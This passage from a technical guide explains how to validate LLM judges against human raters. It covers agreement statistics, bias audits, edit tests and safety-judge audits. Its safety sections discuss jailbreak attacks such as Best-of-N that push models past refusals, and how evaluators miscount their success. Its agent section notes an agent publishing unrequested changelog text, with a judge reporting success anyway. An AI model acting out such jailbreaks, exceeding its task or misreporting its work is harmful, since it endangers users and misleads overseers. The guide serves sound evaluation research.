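A score above 1 shows only that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other. On readability, where humans agreed barely more than random scorers would, several judges had scores near or above 1, with wide margins of error. He et al. therefore advise reporting the score alongside separate results for items the raters agreed on and items they disagreed on.

### Tests for replacing a human rater

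A matched baseline shows whether a judge falls short of a human, but not how large a shortfall is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a yes/no decision. Their test needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters whom the judge matches, and the share whom the omitted rater matches. Suppose three raters choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. Against the rater who chose B, the judge scores 1 and the rater 0. Against either of the others, judge and rater both score 0.5, which is a tie. For numerical ratings, use distance from the remaining raters instead.
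2. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Deduct an allowance from the rater's share, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than what remains.
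4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the fact that several tests on the same data give more chances of a lucky win.
5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

A judge can "win" while being somewhat worse than the person it replaces. Suppose it does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. Given enough items, the judge wins, because 70% is more than the expert's 85% minus the allowance of 20 percentage points. Whether cheaper ratings justify accepting a somewhat worse judge depends on how serious a mistake would be, so anyone reporting a pass should state the allowance.

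Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten data sets. At least one model passed, with at least one way of prompting, on every data set except MT-Bench, the source of the "over 80% agreement" figure. GPT-4o matched the majority of MT-Bench's expert raters 68% of the time and, without worked examples in its prompt, beat none of them in the test. When judging summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency with the source.

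Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always predicts the majority vote for categorical labels and the mean for numerical ratings. The test therefore penalizes a judge for being right where most raters are wrong.

The test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, takes three human ratings for each and replaces one with the judge's verdict. The judge passes if Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel is reliably not much lower than for the human panel. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most a tenth. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

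Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 (35%) of 201 combinations of model and data set. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%, though trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging persuasiveness.

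About 100 items were often enough. However, Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, because the permitted loss grows as humans disagree more. In their simulations, a judge giving random answers began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. A pass means little on five of the data sets in their main results, where human alpha was below 0.2. These five mostly cover preferences about generated images, video and speech.

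One data set of photographs had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the humans were right 94% of the time, and human labels give the test less information when the majority is often wrong.

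Han and colleagues' Judge's Verdict asks a different question: would the judge stand out in a group of human raters? They had three experts and 54 models score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, with a reference answer to compare against. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the mean human score. Han and colleagues then calculated its average kappa with the three experts and converted it into a z-score:

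z = (judge's kappa − mean human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge counted as human-like if its kappa was within one standard deviation of the human mean (z between −1 and 1). Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the correlation test. Of those, 23 were human-like and four agreed with the experts more than the experts typically agreed with one another. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.82 but fell short on kappa, scoring 0.73 against a human average of 0.80. Han and colleagues leave open whether the four unusually consistent judges were more reliable than people or missed subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

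The standard deviation is unreliable here because three experts form only three pairs. If some pairs happen to agree much more than others, the range widens and worse judges pass. In the published results, the human mean also shifts with the judge under test. A judge with a kappa of 0.78 gets a z-score of almost exactly zero, even though the experts' own average was 0.80. The cut-off of one standard deviation is a convention, and raising it to 1.96 would admit 33 judges instead of 27. All the judges had a reference answer, so a pass doesn't show that a judge can do well without one.

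### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

All the statistics so far compare verdicts on single items. Someone running a leaderboard may care only whether the judge ranks the systems in the right order. A judge can do this well even if its verdicts on single items are unreliable.

Suppose humans approve 80% of the responses from system A, 60% from B and 40% from C, with 1,000 responses from each. A judge that gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, at random, will approve about 62% from A, 54% from B and 46% from C. Agreement on single items is 70% and kappa is only 0.39, but the judge still ranks the systems correctly because its error rate is the same for all three. The gaps between them shrink from 20 points to 8, which the later section on correcting results addresses.

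Conversely, a judge can agree closely with humans and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose humans approve 82% of the responses from system D and 80% from E, and a judge agrees with them on 95% of the responses from each. Its only errors are rejecting good responses from D and accepting bad ones from E. The judge then approves 77% from D and 85% from E. Kappa is 0.84, which is excellent by the usual standards, but the judge ranks E above D. This could happen if E wrote in a style the judge liked.

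Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the first pattern in *EUDAIMONIA*, which tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy emotional attachment. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged the same set of almost 90,000 possible rule violations. On single items, pairs of judges agreed only moderately, with kappas from 0.49 to 0.72. But when the judges ranked 29 models and model settings by violation rate, the rank correlations were at least 0.96. The rates themselves were less consistent, with GPT-5.4 giving every model a rate 2 to 13 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 did.

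These correlations compare the judges with each other, so they can't reveal a bias the judges share. Huang and colleagues compared the judges with people only on single items. In their first check of 90 items, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with individual annotators, against 0.76 between two annotators. In a second check of 180 items, the figures were 0.65 and 0.73. The comparisons are fair because both figures in each pair measure agreement with individual humans. In both checks, the judge agreed with annotators slightly less than annotators agreed with each other.

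High rank correlation is also easier to reach when the systems differ widely. Here the violation rates ranged from about 14% to 68%, so moderate errors could not move the best models near the worst, but models with similar rates did change places. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a lower violation rate than Qwen3-1.7B (58.8% against 61.5%), but when Gemini 3.1 Pro was, Qwen3-1.7B had the lower rate (51.5% against 55.0%).

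For a leaderboard, the check should therefore include human ratings of responses from every system, or at least from those whose ranking is in doubt. A judge that filters training data, supplies rewards or decides whether a reply is dangerous needs to agree well with humans on individual items, because each verdict has its own consequences.

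## Finding where the judge and human raters part

An agreement statistic shows how much a judge and human raters disagree, but not why. Two judges can each disagree with people on 20% of items, one because it scores bulleted lists too highly and the other because it can't assess the mathematics. To find the cause, someone has to go through the individual disagreements, sort them and test the likely explanations.

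### Collecting and sorting the disagreements

The best items to examine first are those where all the human raters agreed with each other and the judge disagreed with them. When the raters are split, a judge that disagrees with the majority may only have sided with the minority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the judges of that time picked a winner even when annotators disagreed, though a tie would have been the better verdict.

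Items on which the human raters all agree but the judge disagrees are scarce. In the 300-item plan described earlier, about half the items would get three identical ratings. If the judge disagreed on a tenth of those, there would be about 15 cases, enough to read one by one but too few to establish a pattern.

Some disagreements come from the order of the responses rather than their content. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that each of three models agreed with people about 70% of the time on a large set of chat responses. People chose the second response almost exactly half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Running each pair in both orders identifies the verdicts that depend on position, which can then be grouped separately. Judges and raters can also disagree because they saw different information, a cause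 worth ruling out early. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts check the verdicts on 100 records of AI agents at work, using the same prompts, completion criteria and database changes as the judge.

The next step is to look for features that the judge favors more than human raters do, which requires measuring both. *DSArena* (2026) examined 500 comparisons between data-science agents and found that LLM judges chose the agent that had made more tool calls 67.9% of the time, and the one that had produced more files 71.7% of the time. Human voters also favored these agents, 60.6% and 64.9% of the time, so the judges differed from them by just seven percentage points or so on each feature. Even so, the leaderboards calculated from the judges' verdicts matched the human one only loosely.

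### How HUB-J finds and measures biases

In November 2026, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University published HUB-J, a framework that automates this kind of audit. *Auditing the Judge* explains that HUB-J extracts possible biases from cases where the judge and humans disagree. It then takes cases where they agree, adds one suspected feature to the input, and counts how often the judge's verdict changes. Using separate cases matters because a feature chosen for being common among the disagreements would look important if it were measured on those same disagreements.

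The researchers drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model verdicts from five public preference data sets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). The average reversal rates for five features were:

| Feature | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list format | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
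| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The list format reversed 39.4% of verdicts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In a separate test on held-out cases, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6%.

The rates near the bottom of the table are hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts a neutral rewording would reverse, since some verdicts are close enough to change after almost any edit. Some of the reversals for lists could be correct, because turning an answer into a comprehensive list may add points that it lacked. Having people compare the edited versions too would help show whether those reversals are correct. The next section covers how to design edits that avoid this problem.

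HUB-J starts from cases where the judge and human raters disagree, so it can't find a bias they share, such as a liking for a confident tone. In *BiasScope* (2026), a "teacher" model adds known biases to a data set and looks for further ones in how the judge responds. This method can start without human disagreement and is easy to run on a large scale, but people wouldn't necessarily object to a feature that changes the judge's verdicts. The two methods probably work best together, with people checking what the automated search finds.

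### Deciding what caused a disagreement

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* that a gap between a judge and human raters may reflect a bias in the judge, a bias in the humans or a harmless difference. They treat the judge's verdict as a human preference score plus adjustments for features of the response, and estimate the size of each adjustment. The adjustments show how far the judge departs from human raters when, say, a response is long, but not who is right, because the method takes the human score as its starting point.

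In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) traced disagreements about harmful replies to several causes. They ran eight evaluators on 1,040 replies that two older Llama models had given under one type of attack. The evaluators were a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different prompts. One of the researchers labelled every reply and counted 48 as harmful. The evaluators' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. All eight counted 918 of the replies as failed attacks and 10 as successful ones. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful replies.

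Some of the evaluators applied different definitions of harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two safety classifiers flagged the story for violence, while a third classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to misinformation requests. Someone has to decide whether the test should count every reply that complies with a harmful request or only those that could do damage, because more human labels would not settle such cases.

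Other disagreements were plain mistakes. The same OpenAI classifier, which reads the reply without the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. A third group came from the cutoff for harm applied after judging. One of the GPT-4o judges scored harm from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

The choice of evaluator changed which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's, which is no real difference. The classifier supplied with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI's classifier put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier's rate for Llama-3 was low because it missed 16 of the model's 26 harmful replies, mostly on misinformation, and OpenAI's was high because it flagged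 32 of the model's refusals. Wan and colleagues caution that their labels come from one person, who couldn't always check whether a claim was false.

This kind of confusion is probably common in safety research. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on testing models with harmful requests and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or let the evaluator decide what counted as harm.

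The judge's own prompt may also cause the disagreement. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that graded answers to questions about videos and had worked examples of verdicts in its prompt. When half or fewer of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. When most were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers on one data set and 83% on another, which was 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. Only one set of examples had mostly acceptances, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Studying the responses would not reveal this problem, but the prompt is easy to check, and it is a sensible first check when nearly all of a judge's errors go in one direction.

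### Research plans, papers and program feedback

LLM judges can be much stricter than experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare AI-written research plans for 100 goals and mark them against rubrics, with three experts assessing each goal. A jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also marked plans. In one comparison, the jury's majority verdict passed only 34.9% of the rubric items the experts had passed and failed 96.8% of those they had failed. Kappa was 0.136, and it was still low, at 0.297, when the jury used the same guidelines as the experts.

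The experts and the jury were partly applying different standards, so the experts weren't necessarily right when the two disagreed. Goel and colleagues describe the experts as generally lenient, because they passed an item even if the plan addressed it imperfectly. Under the jury's usual instructions, one vague or poorly justified passage was enough to fail an item. Someone who wanted the judge to match the experts would first have to choose between these standards. The strict marking was still useful in training. A model trained on rubric verdicts from an earlier copy of itself wrote plans that the experts preferred to the original model's in 70% of comparisons.

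For a more recent audit, *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists wrote rubrics for open research problems before seeing any AI-written papers on them. The rubrics covered nearly all the criticisms that the scientists later made of the papers. But one expert complained that the papers didn't guide the reader through their findings, which no rubric item could easily capture. *Into the Unknown* therefore recommends LLM judges for checking the conditions a scientist sets in advance and experts for deciding whether a paper has merit. When each model judged the same 52 submissions four times, GPT-6 Astra was about 90% consistent with itself on the rubric items specific to each problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 was about 95% consistent. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake.

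Judges err in the opposite direction on another kind of expert work, feedback on faulty code. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a study in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged that feedback. The models recognised good feedback reliably but caught less than 25% of the bad feedback. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that high overall accuracy can hide this failure, because most feedback is good.

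So whether LLM judges are too strict or too lenient varies from case to case. A change that fixed the feedback judge by making it stricter would make the jury that evaluates research plans worse.

### Medicine and languages other than English

In medicine, there are often no human labels to compare a judge with. Goel and colleagues trained a second model to write medical research plans but could afford expert ratings only for machine learning. For the medical plans, they had the three judges compare the trained model with the original. GPT-5-Thinking preferred the trained model in 60.7% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 69.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.5%. At least one of these rates would have been far from the doctors' own. The disagreement is a sign that experts are needed, but it doesn't show which judge to trust.

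Evidence on languages other than English is similarly scarce. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), Son, Ko and colleagues listed non-English prompts among the areas where the effectiveness of judges was in doubt. Recent audits often leave these out. *Automated Concept Discovery* removed non-English conversations from its data, and Wan and colleagues used only English requests. A judge's result on English text is therefore weak evidence about its verdicts in Korean or Swahili. A team whose product has users in several languages needs a separate sample for each language it cares about, rated by people who speak that language well. When the judge and the raters disagree on such a sample, translating the disputed responses into English and judging them again can help to find the cause. If the verdict then matches the human label, the language is a likely cause, though the translation may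 also have removed an error or a clumsy phrase.

### Records of AI agents at work

An agent that uses a website or a computer leaves a long record of actions, and a good final result doesn't rule out a bad step along the way. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) therefore asked experts several questions about each web agent's record: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Buying several irrelevant products along with the right one, for example, is a side effect whether or not the task counts as a success.

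Subramanian ran recent generative judges on these records. When the judges called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time (their precision), but they identified only 35% to 65% of the successful runs (their recall). They did far worse on side effects, where their F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are, was 27% to 34%. Their F1 score for repetition was 84% to 90%.

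The difference makes sense because a judge can see a loop in the record and check success against the user's request. The request doesn't list unwanted side effects, so the judge has to check whether each action was wanted. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gives an example from longer computer tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 reported success although the agent had published changelog text that nobody had requested. Long records make the task harder for cheaper judges. On long inputs generally, even the strongest decision models in Subramanian's tests were 10 to 12 points behind GPT-5.6.

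A single pass or fail label would hide all of this. Someone auditing an agent judge should collect a separate human label for side effects, especially if the agent can spend money, delete files or publish things.

### The safety audit that found judges near chance

Safety judges have received the harshest audit so far, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* by Schwinn and colleagues. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, leaving some requests unchanged and using four kinds of attack to get others past the models' refusals. They then collected 6,642 human labels for the replies. They supplied 2,370 themselves, and workers hired through the labelling company Labelbox supplied the rest after passing a quiz. Raters scored replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

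Four widely used safety judges did little better than guessing on a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for every combination of model and attack. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unchanged requests, the figure mentioned in the first section, and up to 58% on replies from a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Changing the score at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't help. On Llama's replies, a judge called JailJudge had a 0.48 to 0.64 probability of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

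However, the raters saw only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered the replies this way to avoid paying people to read thousands of obvious refusals. The raters found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful (about 22%) and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged about 78% of them. The paper's text swaps the two percentages.

This selection makes the set hard by construction. Suppose a judge screens 10,000 replies, of which 60 are harmful. It flags 50 of the harmful replies and 180 harmless ones. It classifies 98.1% of the replies correctly, but only 22% of its flags are correct. If a test set contains the 50 harmful replies it flagged and 50 of the harmless replies it flagged, an exact copy of the judge would flag all 100 and score only 50%, the same as a coin flip.

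The near-chance results therefore mean that the four judges could barely separate StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistakes, presumably because similar things confuse all of them. They don't mean that safety judges do no better than chance on ordinary replies. An audit of flagged replies alone also can't measure how much harm StrongREJECT missed.

The finding still matters for attack success rates, which are calculated from flagged replies. Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags even one reply, and the Best-of-N method may try up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, 10,000 harmless replies will produce about ten flags, and the attack will appear to succeed even though the model never gave a harmful answer.

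Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Suppose one attack has a reported rate of 95% and the judge's precision for it is 20%, while another has a reported rate of 60% and a precision of 50%. The corrected rates are 19% and 30%, so the second attack now ranks higher.

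The corrected figure can also be too low. It gives the chance that one flagged reply is harmful, but a search like Best-of-N may produce many flagged replies to the same request. With a precision of 22%, ten flagged replies would include at least one harmful one 92% of the time if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request is likely to wrongly flag others. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first, and a person can then read them. The section on correcting and reporting results discusses the formula further.

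### The audit of 596 HarmBench completions

A smaller audit from June 2026 found that one of the same judges did much better. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) used 596 replies from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The HarmBench classifier matched that label on 90.1% of the replies. Gao also used a short prompt to have three small open chat models judge whether each reply complied with the harmful request.

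The precision and recall that Gao reports are enough to work out the attack success rate that each judge would have given for the same 596 replies:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% |
| Human majority | | | 45% |

The classifier missed almost nothing but flagged about 50 harmless replies. The chat models were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the harmful replies. Depending on the judge, a developer could report that an attack succeeds half the time or almost never. These errors are hard to see from accuracy alone. Qwen2.5-3B was right on 57% of the replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would have been right on 55%.

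These results are weak evidence about the best current judges. The three chat models are small and date from 2024, and Gao didn't test a frontier model or try to improve the prompt, which may account for some of the missed harm. The results do show that a general chat model with a plausible prompt can fail badly as a safety judge, and that someone could easily use it without noticing the failures.

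### Why the same judge passes one audit and fails another

Several audits tested the same judges and got very different results:

| Judge | Audit | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | Its own validation set, 45% harmful | Precision 84%, recall 97% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | One attack on two Llama models, 5% harmful | Precision 82%, recall 56% |
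| HarmBench classifier | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged replies to unchanged requests, half harmful | Accuracy from 45% to 58% on two models |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | As above | Precision 69%, recall 94% |

Llama Guard 3 was also among the four judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Yet it agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), with a kappa of 0.90.

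Part of the difference comes from which replies people labelled. Gao's 596 replies include both those the classifier flagged and those it passed, so easy refusals raise the classifier's score. Schwinn and colleagues rated only flagged replies, which excluded most of the easy cases.

Distribution shift explains another part of the disagreement. The HarmBench classifier did well on replies from its own validation set and worse on replies from elsewhere. Schwinn and colleagues distinguish three sources of this shift. An attack can produce garbled or unusual text unlike anything in the judge's training data. A new model may phrase its refusals and half-refusals differently from the models developers used to check the judge. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others, as subtle propaganda is harder to spot than an explicit threat. These effects interact. Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unchanged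 requests were among the hardest to judge, but the large Gemma model's replies to unchanged requests were considerably easier.

The two sets' different shares of harmful replies can't explain the whole change in the classifier's performance. In Gao's audit, it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. At that rate, it would have made about 160 such errors in Wan and colleagues' set, but it made only 6. It also missed 44% of the harmful replies in that set, compared with 3% in Gao's. Both error rates changed, so nobody could have predicted its performance on the second set from the first.

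The audits also use different definitions of harmful. Schwinn and colleagues' raters counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. Wan and colleagues applied that rule to weapons and hacking, but required fake news to be plausible enough to do damage. No one has run these judges on a single set of replies with both flagged and unflagged replies labelled under both definitions, so we can't say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

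Shifts also affect current models. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators and compared their joint verdict with 600 human labels, including some for replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agreement was 89.0%, but the evaluators missed 23.6% of the replies that people labeled as successful attacks. They missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model that is weak in biology would look safer on this measure than one equally weak in cybersecurity. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the opposite error, with false positives making attacks look stronger than they were.

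The same thing happens outside safety. An LLM judge of psychological depth in stories had agreed strongly with people in the setting where researchers first tested it. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) then used it to compare stories that newer models wrote with and without reasoning. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The original test had not revealed this bias because it did not include stories like these. The bias appeared in five configurations of the judge and was partly linked to surface style.

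The remedy is to check a judge on every kind of response that the conclusions depend on. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a study of models with unusual architectures, did this with 300 replies sampled across the conditions its claims depended on. Human ratings were close to the judge's in most conditions. But in one control condition on RWKV, one of these models, the judge had labeled 32.3% of replies harmful, and people found far fewer. An overall kappa of 0.90 alone would not have revealed this error.

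## Testing whether length, formatting and tone sway the judge

Answers containing lists also tend to be longer and more technical, so a judge that often disagrees with people about them may be reacting to the length or technical content instead of the lists. A tester can separate these explanations with a controlled edit, which turns an answer into a list and keeps everything else the same, and then check whether the verdict changes. The share of verdicts that change is called the flip rate.

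Much of the material for these tests comes from CALM, a benchmark for twelve judge biases that Ye, Wang and colleagues released in 2024. It contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, plus versions of those pairs where GPT-4-Turbo added padding, an invented citation or an emotional tone.

### How to run a controlled-edit test

1. Choose pairs on which human raters agreed about the better answer, so that there is a settled preference to compare against.
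2. Change one surface feature of one answer. In a separate test, make the same change to the other answer instead.
3. Check that the edit left the substance alone.
4. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, before and after the edit.
5. Have it judge the unedited pairs a second time, to see how many verdicts change anyway.
6. Ask human raters who have not seen the originals to compare the edited pairs.

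Suppose the judge compares 250 pairs in both orders, giving 500 verdicts. After the edit, 60 verdicts change, a flip rate of 12%. When the judge compares the unedited pairs again, 15 verdicts change, or 3%, so the edit accounts for about 9 of the 12 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is between 3 and 4.5 points, depending on how often both verdicts on a pair change together.

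Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the excess, and they count a judge as biased only if the entire 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points. The judge in the example may or may not meet that threshold. Subtracting the changes seen on plain repeats matters more for some judges than others. On CALM's everyday user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts on a plain repeat, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed 2%.

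The direction of the changes also matters. If 50 of the 60 changed verdicts moved to the edited answer and 10 moved away from it, the judge favors the feature. If 30 moved each way, the edit mostly changed verdicts that were already close.

A judge can also penalize a feature, so a test needs to edit each answer in turn. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they added it to the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. The models were avoiding the answer with the citation in both cases, but testing only the worse answer would have made this look like good judgment.

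Including a neutral edit for comparison also helps. Lukassen and colleagues added notes saying that an answer's author belonged to a group that faces discrimination, such as refugees, and the typical decision model changed 3% of its verdicts beyond chance. A note saying that the author was a software engineer changed 4%. Without that comparison, the 3% could have been mistaken for a small prejudice. In a test of tone or formatting, the neutral edit could be a light rewording that keeps the style.

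It is hard to check that a rewrite preserves the original's substance. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 compare CALM's rewrites with the originals. For most kinds of edit, 83% to 100% of the rewrites passed, but only 6% of those that added a citation with a quotation did. Using models for this check is cheap, but they may miss the same problems as the judges, and these two models were also among the judges being tested, so a person should read at least a sample of the rewrites.

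Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ratings shows whether a changed verdict is a fault. If the edit also changes 4% of the raters' choices, after allowing for how often they change their minds anyway, the judge overreacts by about 5 percentage points rather than 9. Published tests skip this step more often than any other.

Surface features mostly affect close calls, so a test made up of pairs with a clear winner will understate how much they sway a judge comparing two similar systems. Across most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, 30% of the verdicts that decision models gave with less than 60% confidence changed after an edit, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%. Adding some pairs of equal quality, where a tie is the right verdict, helps to correct the underestimate.

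Flip rates also miss smaller effects. With citations, swapped positions, claimed majorities and emotional tone, the typical decision model moved its probability by more than 10 points on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its verdict. These shifts don't affect win counts, but they matter if the probability serves as a reward in training.

### Tone and citations

Subramanian applied CALM's edits to four configurations of current generative judges, with 150 pairs for each kind of edit. The order test in the last row used JudgeBench instead. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed:

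| Edit | GPT-5.6, no reasoning | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Opus 5.5, reasoning | Haiku 5.5, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer made angry | 91 | 86 | 91 | 69 |
| Better answer made fearful | 82 | 78 | 71 | 82 |
| Better answer made sad | 79 | 69 | 58 | 79 |
| Worse answer made cheerful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Fake book citation in worse answer | 33 | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Fake web citation in worse answer | 32 | 30 | 27 | 28 |
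| Worse answer made longer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Answers swapped | 10 | 1 | 3 | 29 |

Subramanian did not run the generative judges twice on the same pairs, so some of each figure is noise. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated the questions that CALM uses for tone and length without changing the input, five generative judges from 2026 changed fewer than 3% of their verdicts. This suggests that the 3% for added length could be mostly noise, but the figures for tone could not.

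The tone results are weaker evidence of a fault in the judges than they appear, even though the judges had instructions to put correctness first and not to reward a confident tone. In the pairs that CALM uses for this test, both answers are correct, and one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite can easily make an explanation less clear, in which case the other answer really is better. Subramanian's auditors checked that the rewrites kept the final answer and the substance, but that doesn't rule out a loss of clarity.

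Lukassen and colleagues raise the same concern. They found that some emotional rewrites changed the verdict of almost every generative judge while others changed almost none, so the outcome depended far more on the rewrite than on the judge. Either those response pairs are hard for any model, or some rewrites damaged more than the tone. Only human ratings of the same rewrites could show which, and nobody has collected them, though most people would probably also mark down an angry explanation of a maths problem.

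These judges seem to penalise emotion more than they reward it, since a cheerful tone barely helped the worse answer. That would also explain why JudgeBiasBench, a newer benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, found much smaller effects. It adds emotional tone to the worse answer and removes it from the better one. These changes reversed only 3% to 8% of the correct verdicts of its four strongest general-purpose judges, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini.

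Citations appear to work the same way. Subramanian doesn't say whether the 30% of verdicts that changed moved towards the fake citation or away from it. Using the same citations, Lukassen and colleagues found that decision models moved away from the cited answer, and that 2026 generative judges did much the same when the citation was on the better answer. Many of Subramanian's changed verdicts were therefore probably corrections. This is consistent with JudgeBiasBench, where a citation added to the worse answer reversed only 3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 28% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

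CALM described judges as trusting citations too much, so newer models may now trust them too little. But marking down these citations may not be a mistake, since they are invented and some are implausible. A careful expert might do the same. A fair test would add real, relevant sources to the better answer and see whether the judge still picks the other answer.

### Formatting

The clearest test of formatting alone comes from Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, and it used models from 2024 and 2025. Soumik wrote up the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, and asked five judges which version was better. On 30 of these pairs, Soumik and a volunteer also chose the version they would rather read:

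| Rater | Chose markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Two people, average | 57% |

Soumik concludes that four of the five judges are biased, but the comparison with humans relies on only two people. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik puts the margin of error on their average at 13 points, so the true figure could be as high as 70%, close to Llama's rate though still far below Gemini's.

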